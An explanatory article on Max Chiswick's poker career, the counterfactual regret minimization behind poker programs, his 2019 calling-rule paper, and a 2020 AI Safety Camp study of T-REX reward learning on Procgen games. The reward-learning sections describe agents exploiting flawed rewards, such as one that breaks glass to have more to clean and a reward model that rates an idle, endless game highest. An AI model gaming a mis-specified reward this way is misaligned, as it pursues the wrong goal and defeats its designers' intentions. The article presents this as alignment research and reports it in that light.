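# Max Chiswick: professional poker, poker AI and AI safety research

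## Professional poker and research on poker AI, 2008–2019

Max Chiswick (1985–2025) was a professional online poker player who later studied the algorithms behind poker-playing programs. His work consists of a 2017 master's thesis, a 2019 strategy paper, a 2020 group project on AI safety, and a series of tutorials and courses. According to the memorial post *Max Chiswick (1985–2025)*, the tutorials and courses included Poker Camp, which was still under way when he died in January 2025.

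### Online play and the 2009 bet

Chiswick graduated from Northwestern University in 2008 and, as Weiss recounts in *My Friend Max*, played poker online until 2013. He nearly always played no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones over four rounds of betting, and may bet any amount up to all their chips. He played mostly on the site PokerStars, at middle stakes, and by his own count played about ten million hands, usually at more than 20 tables at a time.

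In *AI, poker, and mind games, with Max Chiswick*, a podcast interview from late 2024, McKenzie points out that a skilled player folds 80% or more of hands without facing an interesting decision, so they can play extra tables while they would otherwise be waiting. PokerStars allowed 24 tables at once. Chiswick tiled them across the screen and, like most serious players at the time, used software that displayed statistics beside each opponent's name, such as the share of hands the opponent chose to play. A typical table held five regulars and one weaker player, and often broke up within moments of the weaker player going broke.

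The site also rewarded volume by returning part of the rake, the fee it took from pots, through a loyalty scheme with six levels. The top level, Supernova Elite, required a million points in a calendar year. In *The Quest for Supernova Elite*, Lessinger (2010) put its total value at between $110,000 and $125,000 and reported that 39 players reached it in 2007 and 209 in 2009. The share of rake returned rose with each level. The Poker Bank's *PokerStars Rakeback* lists 11.4% at the gold level and 37.5 to 40% at the top. A player could therefore break even at the tables, or lose a little, and still earn a good income. The magazine Card Player described one winning player, Andrew Li, who still earned more from the points than from any other source. Lessinger warned in *The Many Benefits of Supernova Elite* (2010) that chasing the top level forces people to play more tables than they can play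 well.

In 2009, his first full year as a professional, Chiswick set out to reach the top level and then go well beyond it, to three million hands, which he calculated would take about 30 hours a week. By June he had played about 300,000. He bet two friends that he would finish, giving them 3-to-1 odds, so he stood to lose $30 for every $10 he could win. He needed at least a 75% chance of success to break even on average. He chose the bad terms deliberately, to motivate himself.

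Chiswick nearly missed his target because he didn't reach one million hands until the end of September. He played another million in October and November, which left almost a million for December. He started playing on a second site as well to get to around 30 tables, hired a friend to keep him awake, and averaged 17 hours a day for the month. He played about 990,000 hands in December, or about 1,900 an hour. He believed it was the most anyone had played in a month above the lowest stakes.

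He won the bet just before New Year, but the quality of his play had collapsed by then. He told McKenzie that he had folded the best possible hand in large pots because he had not noticed the table, and that losses in the final stretch wiped out much of his winnings from the bet. Stronger players who sat at fewer tables could also exploit high-volume players like him. Looking back, he thought that fewer tables, better decisions and more money per hand would have improved his skill more.

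The games soon got harder. A 2006 US law had made it difficult for poker sites to process payments, and the publicly traded operators had left the US market. On April 15, 2011, a date poker players call Black Friday, American prosecutors closed the three biggest remaining sites to US players. Recreational Americans, whose losses the professionals depended on, stopped playing. Many American professionals moved abroad and kept playing, which left a stronger pool of players. Over the next few years, the first commercial "solvers" appeared, programs that compute near-perfect play for a given situation, and serious players began to study their output. Chiswick left the game in 2013 and later enrolled at the Technion, a university in Haifa, to study the methods behind these programs.

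### What it means to solve a poker game

Solving a two-player poker game means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Poker players call this game theory optimal play, or GTO. *AI Poker Tutorial* (2020), which Chiswick wrote for poker players and programmers, explains the idea with a game in which one player may only go all-in or fold, and the other may only call or fold. If the first player goes all-in very often, the second should call more. That makes going all-in less attractive, so the first does it less often. When neither can improve by adjusting further, the two frequencies form an equilibrium.

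In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each action a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins an average of 0.25 points a game, because it wins half the games and loses a quarter. An opponent who notices can beat it by playing scissors. In poker, equilibrium play does profit from some mistakes, such as calling a bet with a hand that cannot win, but it still wins less than it could against weak opponents.

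Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn solved by hand in 1950, is the smallest poker game with any real strategy. The deck has three cards, such as an ace, a king and a queen. Two players each put in one chip, take one card and have one chip left to bet. The first player bets or checks. If the first player bets, the second calls or folds. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet. A second check ends the betting, while a bet means the first player must call or fold. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

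Some choices are obvious. Nobody should call with the queen or fold the ace, and betting the king is pointless, because only an ace will call. The rest comes from making the opponent indifferent. Suppose the first player bets the queen as a bluff, risking one chip to win the two in the pot. Half the time the opponent has the ace and calls. The other half the opponent has the king and calls with some probability a. The bluff is worth

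½(−1) + ½[a(−1) + (1 − a)(2)] = ½ − (3/2)a

and giving up is worth zero, so the bluff neither gains nor loses when a = 1/3. The same reasoning fixes the other frequencies:

| Decision | Queen | King | Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player bets | y/3 | never | y |
| Second player calls a bet | never | 1/3 | always |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | never | always |
| First player checks, then calls a bet | never | (1 + y)/3 | always |

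Because y can be anything from 0 to 1, the first player has a range of equilibrium strategies. With each of them, the first player loses an average of one eighteenth of a chip per hand because acting first is a disadvantage. The solution has the second player bluff, and the first player too whenever y is above zero, without relying on psychology.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

Poker games much more complex than Kuhn poker are impractical to solve by hand. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta published in 2007, can handle much larger games. In CFR, a program plays against itself and shifts towards actions that would have done better.

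The measure of "better" is regret, the payoff of an alternative minus the payoff of what the player actually did. Say a player in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock and loses to paper, for a payoff of −1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. Rock, the action played, has regret 0. The program adds these numbers to a running total R for each action and then applies a rule called regret matching, which sets the probability of each action a in the next round:

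p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b), where R⁺ = max(R, 0) and the sum runs over all actions b.

If no total is positive, it plays every action equally often. If the totals start at zero and become 0, 1 and 2 for rock, paper and scissors, it plays them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Early results are partly luck, so mixing in proportion to regret keeps the other promising actions in use, although always choosing the action with the highest total would be simpler.

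Poker adds hidden cards. A player holding the king cannot tell whether the opponent has the ace or the queen, and so must act the same way in both cases. All the situations that look alike to a player form one information set, which in Kuhn poker means the player's own card plus the betting so far. Each player has six of them, with two possible actions at each, and hence 2⁶ = 64 complete plans for playing the game. One could write out the 64 × 64 table of results and solve it with linear programming, but such tables explode in size as games grow. CFR instead runs regret matching separately at each information set, which in Kuhn poker takes only 12 running totals per player. It works as follows:

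1. Set all totals to zero, so that both players begin by acting at random.
2. Go through the game under the current strategies. At each information set, work out what each action would be worth there, and what the current mix of actions is worth.
3. Take the difference, and multiply it by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that point if the player were trying to get there. This is the counterfactual regret. Add it to the action's total.
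4. Use regret matching to set the new strategy at every information set, and repeat.
5. At the end, output the average of the strategies over all the rounds, counting each by how often the player's own choices would have reached that point.

The first round of Kuhn poker illustrates the weighting. Suppose the first player has the king, has checked, and faces a bet. The opponent, still acting at random, is as likely to bet the queen as the ace, so calling wins or loses two chips with equal probability and is worth 0 on average. Folding loses the one chip already in. The current half-and-half mix is worth −½, so calling is ½ better than the mix. The chance that the first player gets the king is 1/3, and the chance that the opponent bets is 1/2, so the weight is 1/6 and the counterfactual regret of calling is 1/12. The regret of folding is −1/12, so in the next round the program always calls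 in this spot. That is too often, but the opponent's side is also learning. As it bluffs less, calling becomes less profitable, and the average calling frequency gradually moves towards the one in the table above.

The average strategy matters because the current strategy may never settle, as each side keeps reacting to the other. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game cannot exceed the sum of the regrets at the information sets, so it is enough to reduce each one separately. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies then approach a Nash equilibrium. This is not guaranteed with three or more players, although programs built with CFR have played such games well. Neller and Lanctot introduce the algorithm to students with the same two games, using rock-paper-scissors for regret matching and Kuhn poker for CFR.

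### Abstraction and the 2017 thesis

Texas hold'em is too large for this procedure in its plain form. Nebel and Mattmüller's lecture slides, *Game Theory*, give about 10¹⁴ information sets for the two-player game with fixed bet sizes ("limit") and about 10¹⁶¹ for the no-limit game with $20,000 in chips. Researchers therefore used abstraction, which shrinks a game until an algorithm can solve it. Card abstraction groups similar hands so that the program plays them all the same way. Betting abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot and the full pot. By Nebel and Mattmüller's figures, the two together reduce the count to around 10¹². The program solves the smaller game with CFR and then translates the solution back to the real one, where an opponent may bet an amount that the smaller game does not include.

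In 2015, solving a smaller, abstracted version of the game was still the leading approach to large games with hidden information, according to Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm in *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing*. A more detailed abstraction usually produces a stronger player, but researchers at the University of Alberta had found cases where a larger and more accurate abstraction gave a weaker strategy in the full game. The effect of an abstraction therefore has to be measured, and the cleanest measurements come from games small enough to solve without one.

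Chiswick completed his thesis, *Counterfactual Regret Minimization and Abstraction Analysis in Computer Poker*, at the Technion in 2017, according to his personal site. It analyses card abstraction in Kuhn poker and betting abstraction in no-limit Royal Hold'em, which is Texas hold'em played with the 20 cards from ten to ace. Each game isolates one of the two techniques. Kuhn poker has very little betting, but its deck can be expanded to any number of cards for an algorithm to group. Royal Hold'em has only 190 possible starting hands, down from 1,326 with a full deck, but players can still bet any amount. The outline of *AI Poker Tutorial* covers the same two games and includes two planned tests for Kuhn poker. One compares how much a perfect opponent could win from each strategy, and the other plays a program that uses abstraction against one that does not.

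Chiswick called the thesis a smaller project than the work at Alberta and Carnegie Mellon University, and the field's rapid progress supports that description. Alberta's early programs had lost badly to knowledgeable players, according to Amii's *How AI Changed Poker* (2021). In 2015 the same group's program Cepheus essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, the first hidden-information game played competitively by people to be solved to that standard. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* credits a faster variant of the algorithm, CFR+. Programs took slightly longer to beat professionals at no-limit. Carnegie Mellon's Claudico lost to professionals in 2015, and its successor Libratus beat top players decisively in 2017. Alberta's DeepStack also beat professionals, a group of 33 according to Burch (2017). It recalculated its strategy during each hand instead of solving one simplified game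 in advance, looking a limited distance ahead and estimating the value of what lay beyond. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon extended the result to games with several players.

### A rule that people can use

The programs' strategies were excellent, but they were stored in enormous files that nobody could read. Human players still learned some lessons from them. When Chiswick played, people usually bet between 50% and 75% of the pot, and bets larger than the pot became respectable because the programs made them. Sam Ganzfried, who had worked on the Carnegie Mellon programs, wanted to extract such lessons systematically, and Chiswick joined him for one attempt. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) examines how often a player should call a bet.

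The standard answer to how often a player should call a bet was the minimum defence frequency (MDF). If the pot is P and the opponent bets b, the MDF is P/(P + b). When a player calls this often, a bluff that cannot win if called breaks even on average, because the bluffer's losses of b when called cancel the gains of P when the player folds. The MDF is 1/2 against a bet the size of the pot and 2/3 against a bet of half the pot. But the formula ignores which cards the players are likely to hold, so it is wrong when the opponent always has the best card and the player should never call.

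Ganzfried and Chiswick therefore added a second quantity, range advantage (RA), which is the probability that the bettor has the better hand plus half the probability of a tie. It is 0.5 when the two sides are even. To find how it should affect the calling frequency, they used a toy game similar to Kuhn poker, with cards numbered 1 to 10. The pot and each player's stack are one unit, and neither player may raise. Each player's card comes from a separate probability distribution, and both can hold the same card. Optimal play depends heavily on these distributions. When all cards are equally likely, in one equilibrium the first player bets the 9, bluffs with the 2 half the time and checks every other card, including the 10 as a trap. When the first player has only 10s and 1s and the opponent always has a middling card, the first player bets every 10 and half of the 1s.

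They generated 100,000 games with random distributions for each of three bet sizes (half the pot, three quarters and the full pot), solved each for an equilibrium, and recorded how often the second player called. Then they fitted formulas to the results. The best linear one was 0.904 × MDF − 0.495 × RA + 0.261. Rounding the coefficients to numbers a person can remember, and never calling more often than the old rule allows, gave their recommendation:

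call with a fraction of hands equal to min(MDF, MDF − 0.5 × RA + 0.25).

Against a pot-sized bet from a bettor with a range advantage of 0.8, the rule gives 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.35, so the player calls with 35% of hands instead of 50%. When the bettor has no advantage, the rule is the same as the old one.

| Formula | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| MDF alone | 0.0086 |
| MDF, refitted | 0.0068 |
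| Rounded linear formula with RA, no cap | 0.0048 |
| The recommended rule | 0.0032 |
| The recommended rule, with 1 − RA when RA exceeds 0.75 | 0.0024 |
| Quadratic formula | 0.0015 |

After taking square roots, the typical error falls from about nine percentage points to a little under six. The quadratic formula is even more accurate, but it has six coefficients, and few people could calculate it at the table.

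The rule does improve play in the toy game, but it is much less clear how far the improvement carries over to hold'em, because the paper has no test with raises, several rounds of betting or the hands that people actually hold when facing a bet. The error measures distance from one equilibrium's calling frequency, not money lost, and some of these games have several equilibria with different frequencies. A player who follows the rule must first estimate the range advantage, which is most of the difficulty in a real hand, and then decide which hands make up the 35%. The rule is weakest when the advantage is greatest, since a player following it would still call a pot-sized bet a quarter of the time when the bettor is certain to have the better hand, and would lose every one of those calls. The version with a separate formula above 0.75 corrects this, but Ganzfried and Chiswick set it aside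 because they counted it as two rules.

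## The 2020 AI Safety Camp project on learned rewards

In 2020, the year after his paper with Ganzfried, Chiswick took part in the fourth edition of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who are new to AI safety research. Small teams work with a research mentor on one project for a few weeks and then write up their findings. The camp describes itself mainly as training, in which people try out a research role. Teams normally finished with ten days together in person, but this edition took place online. It had 32 participants besides the research leads, according to Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned. Arb Research also traced 101 people from the fourth to sixth editions and judged that eight had plausibly changed career towards AI safety after attending.

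Chiswick and his two teammates, Anton Makiievskyi and Liang Zhou, studied reward learning, in which a program learns what to aim for from human feedback. In *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, their draft account of the project, they explain that they wanted to know whether existing methods still work outside the training environment.

### Why learn a reward at all

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives numerical rewards as it acts in an environment. Training makes the actions that lead to more total reward more likely. In blackjack, the reward is the money won or lost on each hand, and in most video games it is the score.

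Many tasks have no such number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where someone would have to write a formula that turns a robot's sensor readings into a measure of success. A formula that is only roughly right can leave a loophole. In the AI Safety Camp team's example, an agent rewarded for cleaning up glass breaks as many glass objects as it can to have more to clean. The team saw this as part of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems follow people's intentions and values. The page for the team's code, also titled *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, describes the wider aim as building agents that are both scalable and aligned.

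Reward learning replaces the handwritten formula with a trained network, the reward model. In Christiano and colleagues' method, a person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. The reward model learns to predict rewards that fit these choices, and the agent trains on the predictions. The person then compares new clips, and the process repeats. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The team compared the approach to spam filtering, where a program that learns from marked messages works better than a handwritten list of suspicious features.

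But a reward model learns from a limited sample of behaviour, and the agent will eventually reach situations that the sample doesn't cover. If the model predicts the wrong rewards in those situations, a more capable agent will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

### Games with new levels

Researchers had mostly tested reward learning for video games on Atari, where the same levels appear in the same order. A reward model that does well there may have learned what good play looks like, or it may just recognise the screens that come up in successful games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by training a reward model on some levels and testing it on others.

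Cobbe and colleagues showed that performance on fixed levels can be misleading. They trained agents on one sequence of levels, in which finishing a level led to the next and any failure ended the run, much as in an Atari game. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers drew levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. In a separate experiment without the fixed order, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

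Those agents trained on the true reward. The team wanted to put the reward model to the same test. They played the games themselves and picked four that differ in how they play and what they reward:

- In Coinrun, the player runs and jumps past enemies, saws and chasms to a coin at the far right.
- In Fruitbot, a robot moves through gaps in walls and collects fruit. About half the objects are not fruit, and picking one up costs more than a piece of fruit earns.
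- Starpilot is a side-scrolling shooter in which enemies fire straight at the player.
- In Bigfish, a small fish grows by eating smaller fish and dies if it touches a larger one. There is a large reward for becoming the biggest.

### How T-REX learns from a ranking

The team chose T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) for the reward model. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. (This is Daniel Brown, not the Noam Brown of the poker programs.) T-REX starts from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of an agent through a game, ranked from worst to best.

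Earlier methods searched for a reward function that made the demonstrator's play look nearly perfect, so an agent trained on that reward rarely did much better than the demonstrator. T-REX instead fits a reward function that explains the ranking of the demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any play look perfect, but it cannot explain why one demonstration is better than another.

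A neural network looks at the screen at each step and outputs a predicted reward. In the Atari version it received the last four frames, with the score and the number of lives blanked out. Adding up the predictions over demonstration i gives a sum Sᵢ. The probability that demonstration j is better than demonstration i is then the softmax of the two sums:

P(j better than i) = exp(Sⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢ) + exp(Sⱼ)].

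If the sums are 2 and 3, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 20.09, and the second demonstration has a 20.09/(7.39 + 20.09) = 73% chance of being the better one. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula and compared it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log P(the higher-ranked demonstration is better), summed over all pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the second demonstration ranks higher and 1.31 if the first does. Training reduces the loss by raising the predicted rewards in the higher-ranked demonstration and lowering them in the lower-ranked one, with larger adjustments when the prediction was wrong.

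Only the difference between the sums matters, so 102 and 103 also give 73%. Adding a constant to every predicted reward therefore doesn't change the probability when two recordings are equally long. The network can learn how moments in a game compare, but the loss does not determine which rewards should be above or below zero. If an agent then trains on predictions that are positive at every step, it gains by making the game last. In their Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues squeezed the predictions into the range from 0 to 1 before training the agent, so every extra step added reward.

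In those experiments, the agent trained with T-REX on 12 demonstrations per game beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. It scored zero in the eighth game, Hero. It did better than the demonstrations in Pong, but the reward model had learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner.

### Snippets and wrong labels

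Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. Brown and colleagues therefore cut snippets from the demonstrations, 50 to 100 steps long in most Atari games, and trained on 6,000 pairs of them. Each snippet inherits the rank of its demonstration, so the network learns to rate a snippet from the better game higher, regardless of what happened in it.

This makes some labels wrong. Suppose two demonstrations earn the following points in each quarter of the game:

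| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse demonstration | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Better demonstration | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 20 |

Matching each quarter of one game with each quarter of the other gives 16 pairs. In four of them, the snippet from the worse game earned more, because that game's third and fourth quarters, with 4 and 5 points, both outscored the first two quarters of the better game. Those four labels are wrong, although the ranking of the two games is right.

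Brown and colleagues reduced the problem by never letting the snippet from the better game start earlier than the one from the worse game. That leaves ten of the 16 pairs, all correctly labelled. But the rule depends on points coming faster as the game goes on. If both games in the table ran in reverse, with the most points at the start, four of the ten remaining pairs would have the wrong label, and the rule would raise the error rate from 25% to 40%. Brown and colleagues noted that the rule also encourages reward functions that rise as the game progresses.

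In a test with a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairwise rankings. However, these were errors in ranking whole demonstrations, in addition to any that the snippets introduced.

### The pipeline and the experiments

The published T-REX code handled Atari games and simulated robots, so the team rewrote its core for Procgen. They trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected, while limiting how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. The whole procedure had six steps:

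1. Train agents on each game with PPO, using the game's true reward.
2. Save copies of the agents, called checkpoints, throughout training, to have players of every standard from beginner to skilled.
3. Pick checkpoints at random and record them on different levels. These recordings are the demonstrations.
4. Train a reward model on some of the demonstrations with T-REX.
5. Test its predictions on demonstrations from other levels.
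6. Train new agents with PPO, with the reward model in place of the true reward.

The team took the ranking in step 4 from the game's own score, so they didn't need to find human judges and could check the predictions against the truth. This also made the test easier than a real application, since people make mistakes. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare Atari demonstrations, the rankings agreed with the true scores on only 63 to 88% of pairs, depending on the game.

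For each of the four games, the team recorded 2,000 demonstrations, each on a different level, and split them into 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. They trained reward models on 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations, with five models at each size, or 45 per game. Each model used a new random seed and a new random draw from the 1,500 training demonstrations. They expected the models trained on few demonstrations to overfit, fitting those recordings closely but doing badly on others, and the models trained on many to do better.

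Every demonstration came from a different level, so each reward model was trained on as many levels as demonstrations. Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 training levels for their standard test because agents begin to generalize at around that number. Most of the team's training sets were much smaller. A reward model may need fewer levels than an agent because it only has to recognize good play, but the smallest sets mainly show how T-REX performs with the amount of data its inventors used.

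### Measuring a reward model

The team used two kinds of measure. The first was the correlation between predicted and true reward, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no consistent relation and −1 when one rises as the other falls. They calculated both the Pearson correlation, which uses the reward values, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only their ranking.

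The second measure was accuracy, the share of snippet pairs for which the model gives the higher total to the snippet from the better demonstration. Guessing would score 50%. Because this measure uses the inherited labels, even a perfect reward model would score below 100%. In the table above, a model that predicted every point correctly would match the labels on only 12 of the 16 pairs, or 75%.

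Early in the project the team heard that Adam Gleave, a researcher at Berkeley, was developing a more robust measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). They emailed him, and he sent them his working paper and code. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) described EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

Researchers usually evaluated a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent did. This doesn't reliably show whether the reward is right, since an agent can do well on a wrong reward or do badly on a good one because its training failed. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

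EPIC compares two reward functions directly, without training an agent. Plain correlation is not enough, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose one version of Coinrun rewards only reaching the coin, while another also rewards each step towards it and penalises each step back by the same amount. The added rewards and penalties cancel out, so the best way to play is the same, but the two reward functions differ a lot from step to step. Researchers call such additions potential shaping. They have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, Φ is a score for each situation, such as closeness to the coin, and γ is a discount on future rewards.

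EPIC first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action, with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over randomly drawn situations S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises the reward for arriving at s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a broad sample of steps and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that always favour the same behaviour, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward, even in a new environment, if the sample covers the steps that occur there.

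EPIC was very close to what the team needed, but after several days they had not got it working in their pipeline. They suspected that their accuracy-based training objective was not good enough. Another obstacle may have been that EPIC needs the reward for jumps between unrelated situations, while Procgen gives rewards only for moves that happen in play. The team was left with correlation and accuracy, plus the older method of training agents on the reward models.

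### Second thoughts about T-REX

The team had begun with the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues and a 2018 extension by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, and came across T-REX in their reading. T-REX was newer and simpler, its code was public, and it needed no further human feedback once it had the ranked demonstrations. After disappointing first results, Makiievskyi and colleagues were no longer sure that T-REX was worth continuing with, and wondered whether one of the older methods would have been a better start. Switching would have taken a lot of time, however, because less working code was available for the older methods. They also asked how much it matters that a method is well known, whether to begin with a basic algorithm or an advanced one, and whether to write code from scratch or adapt existing code.

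The older approach, by Christiano and colleagues, had two advantages for this project. First, in some experiments a program replaced the human judges and compared two clips by the true reward earned in each, so the labels were correct for the clips themselves and the problem of inherited ranks did not arise. Second, the reward model kept receiving comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour, which they found stopped the agent from exploiting the model's weaknesses. T-REX trains the reward model once, without later corrections. That makes it a stricter test of whether a learned reward generalizes, but a failure could come from the snippet labels as easily as from the new levels.

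## What the experiments showed and what later research found

The team's experiments did not show that learned rewards generalize. Chiswick and his teammates described the results in an unfinished draft from July 2020. The draft has placeholders where the plots should be and gives no numbers for accuracy or correlation.

### Decent accuracy and poor agents

Makiievskyi and colleagues found that their reward models had learned something and were decently accurate on snippet pairs. But the correlations between predicted and true reward were erratic and sometimes strongly negative, so some models gave more reward to worse play. New agents that the team trained on the learned rewards played very badly. The team had expected reward models trained on more demonstrations to do better, but the draft does not say whether they did.

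T-REX's loss offers one possible explanation for why accuracy and correlation disagreed. A constant added to every prediction makes no difference to the loss, but it can change which of two whole demonstrations gets the higher total if their lengths differ. Suppose a model makes these predictions for two runs, and a second model makes the same predictions minus 0.5:

| | Steps | First model, per step | First model, total | Second model, per step | Second model, total |
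|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse run | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.4 | −40 |
| Better run | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | −0.3 | −60 |

Both models rank equal-length snippets correctly because the better run gets a higher reward per step. But the second model gives the better run a lower total, because that run accumulates small negative rewards over more steps. If the team calculated correlations over whole demonstrations, this could explain the negative correlations.

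It would also fit one of the team's early fixes, taking the absolute value of each prediction, which got rid of the very negative correlations. In the example, the second model's totals would become 40 and 60, which restores the right order, but the worse run would now earn more per step. The team found little justification for the fix and dropped it.

### Elapsed time as a shortcut

The team plotted the predicted rewards over the course of sample demonstrations and saw a "U" shape. The models predicted negative rewards at the start of a level and gradually higher ones later. Makiievskyi and colleagues concluded that the models were barely learning anything about the games, and that simply rating later moments higher could explain their accuracy.

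A model could learn this habit from the rule Brown and colleagues used to pick snippets, under which the better game's snippet never starts before the other game's. In the earlier example of two games cut into quarters, this rule left ten pairs. The better game's snippet starts later in six of them, and both snippets start at the same point in the other four. A model that used only the starting times would get the six right and guess on the four, for an average accuracy of 80%. With hundreds of possible starting points, ties are rare, so the model would be right nearly every time.

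This explanation is an inference, because the team do not say whether their rewritten code kept the rule. DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, does keep it in its version of T-REX, on the grounds that later moments are usually better than earlier ones. Even without the rule, later snippets would tend to come from better players whenever better players last longer. If one game is twice as long as another, a random snippet from the longer game starts later about 75% of the time.

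The reward models could apparently distinguish early moments from late ones on levels they had never seen. The team suspected that the models were using the backgrounds, because Procgen has a fixed number of them and reuses them across training and test levels. They wanted to remove the backgrounds but had not yet found a way. Other clues include the player's fish in Bigfish, which grows as it eats, and the wall at the end of a Coinrun level, which comes into view only when the player gets there. Such clues work equally well on new levels, so testing on new levels would not show whether a model relied on them.

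In many Atari games, lasting longer really does go with scoring more. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) shows how far this can mislead a reward model. It introduces a version of T-REX that learns many plausible reward functions instead of one. The researchers used it to rate four partly trained agents in the shooting game Beam Rider, along with a player that never did anything:

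| Player | Average predicted total | True score | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 17.1 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| Agent B | 22.7 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| Agent C | 45.5 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| Agent D | 57.6 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | 0 | 99,994 |

The predictions rank the four agents correctly, but the idle player gets the highest rating because its game ran until the emulator stopped it. However, the many reward functions gave that player very different totals. At the pessimistic end of their range (the 5th percentile), its predicted total was −1,557, compared with 7.9 for agent A.

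In Fruitbot, a longer run doesn't always mean a higher score. The longer the robot keeps going, the more fruit it passes, but it also passes more objects that subtract points, so a careless run can lose points as it goes on. A model that rates later moments higher would still reward that run.

After rereading the T-REX paper, the team saw little sign that the paper's agents had learned anything except to survive longer, which probably understates the evidence. Brown and colleagues looked for the screens that their reward models rated highest and lowest. In Beam Rider, the highest-rated screen showed the player destroying an enemy ship, and the lowest showed an enemy shot destroying the player's ship. A reward based only on elapsed time would not single out those moments. The evidence from Space Invaders is weaker, since the lowest-rated screen was the start of a game and the highest had no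 aliens left.

Time can also be a reasonable guide if the demonstrations are good enough. *PROGRESSOR* (2025) presents a reward learner that deliberately assumes experts make steady progress towards a goal. The team could not rely on that assumption because their demonstrations came from players of every skill level, including beginners.

### Attempts to fix the reward models

The most successful change was to train the reward models on the points earned in each snippet instead of the rank inherited from the whole demonstration. Performance improved greatly in several games, which suggests that the inherited labels had caused much of the trouble. But T-REX is meant for tasks where nobody can supply such scores, so the change helped diagnose the problem without solving it.

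Even with the true snippet rewards, the models did not learn Fruitbot's penalties. The predicted reward rose with the true reward when the robot collected fruit, but did not fall with it when the robot hit something else. The loss doesn't determine which predictions should be below zero, but a penalty should still get a lower prediction than a stretch where nothing happens, so this cannot explain the failure.

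Makiievskyi and colleagues suggested that the demonstrations contained too few penalties. Trained agents avoid bad objects, so a model might learn that fruit is good and everything else is neutral. This explanation didn't satisfy the researchers, because they had deliberately included demonstrations by weak players, and a fair number of those had lost points. Adding more weak demonstrations didn't help in preliminary experiments either.

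The team also arranged Procgen levels in a fixed order, as in an Atari game, to test whether the changing levels were the cause. They had no solid results from this when they wrote the draft. They planned to try their code on Atari itself and to check it thoroughly for mistakes.

### What could have gone wrong

The simplest possible explanation is a coding error, which the team could not rule out for the Fruitbot problem. They could have checked their code by running it on Atari and comparing the results with the scores Brown and colleagues had published. If the scores had matched, the next explanation to consider would have been a flaw in T-REX, and the improvement with true snippet rewards is some evidence for that. But the failure could also have come from a wider limit of reward learning on new levels, which could only be tested by trying other methods on the same games. Makiievskyi and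 colleagues say on their code page that they investigated two reward-learning methods, but the draft has results only for T-REX.

Other research makes a general limit less likely. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (December 2020) reports that rewards learned on a limited set of generated levels generalized to new ones. However, it uses a different method and learns from expert demonstrations.

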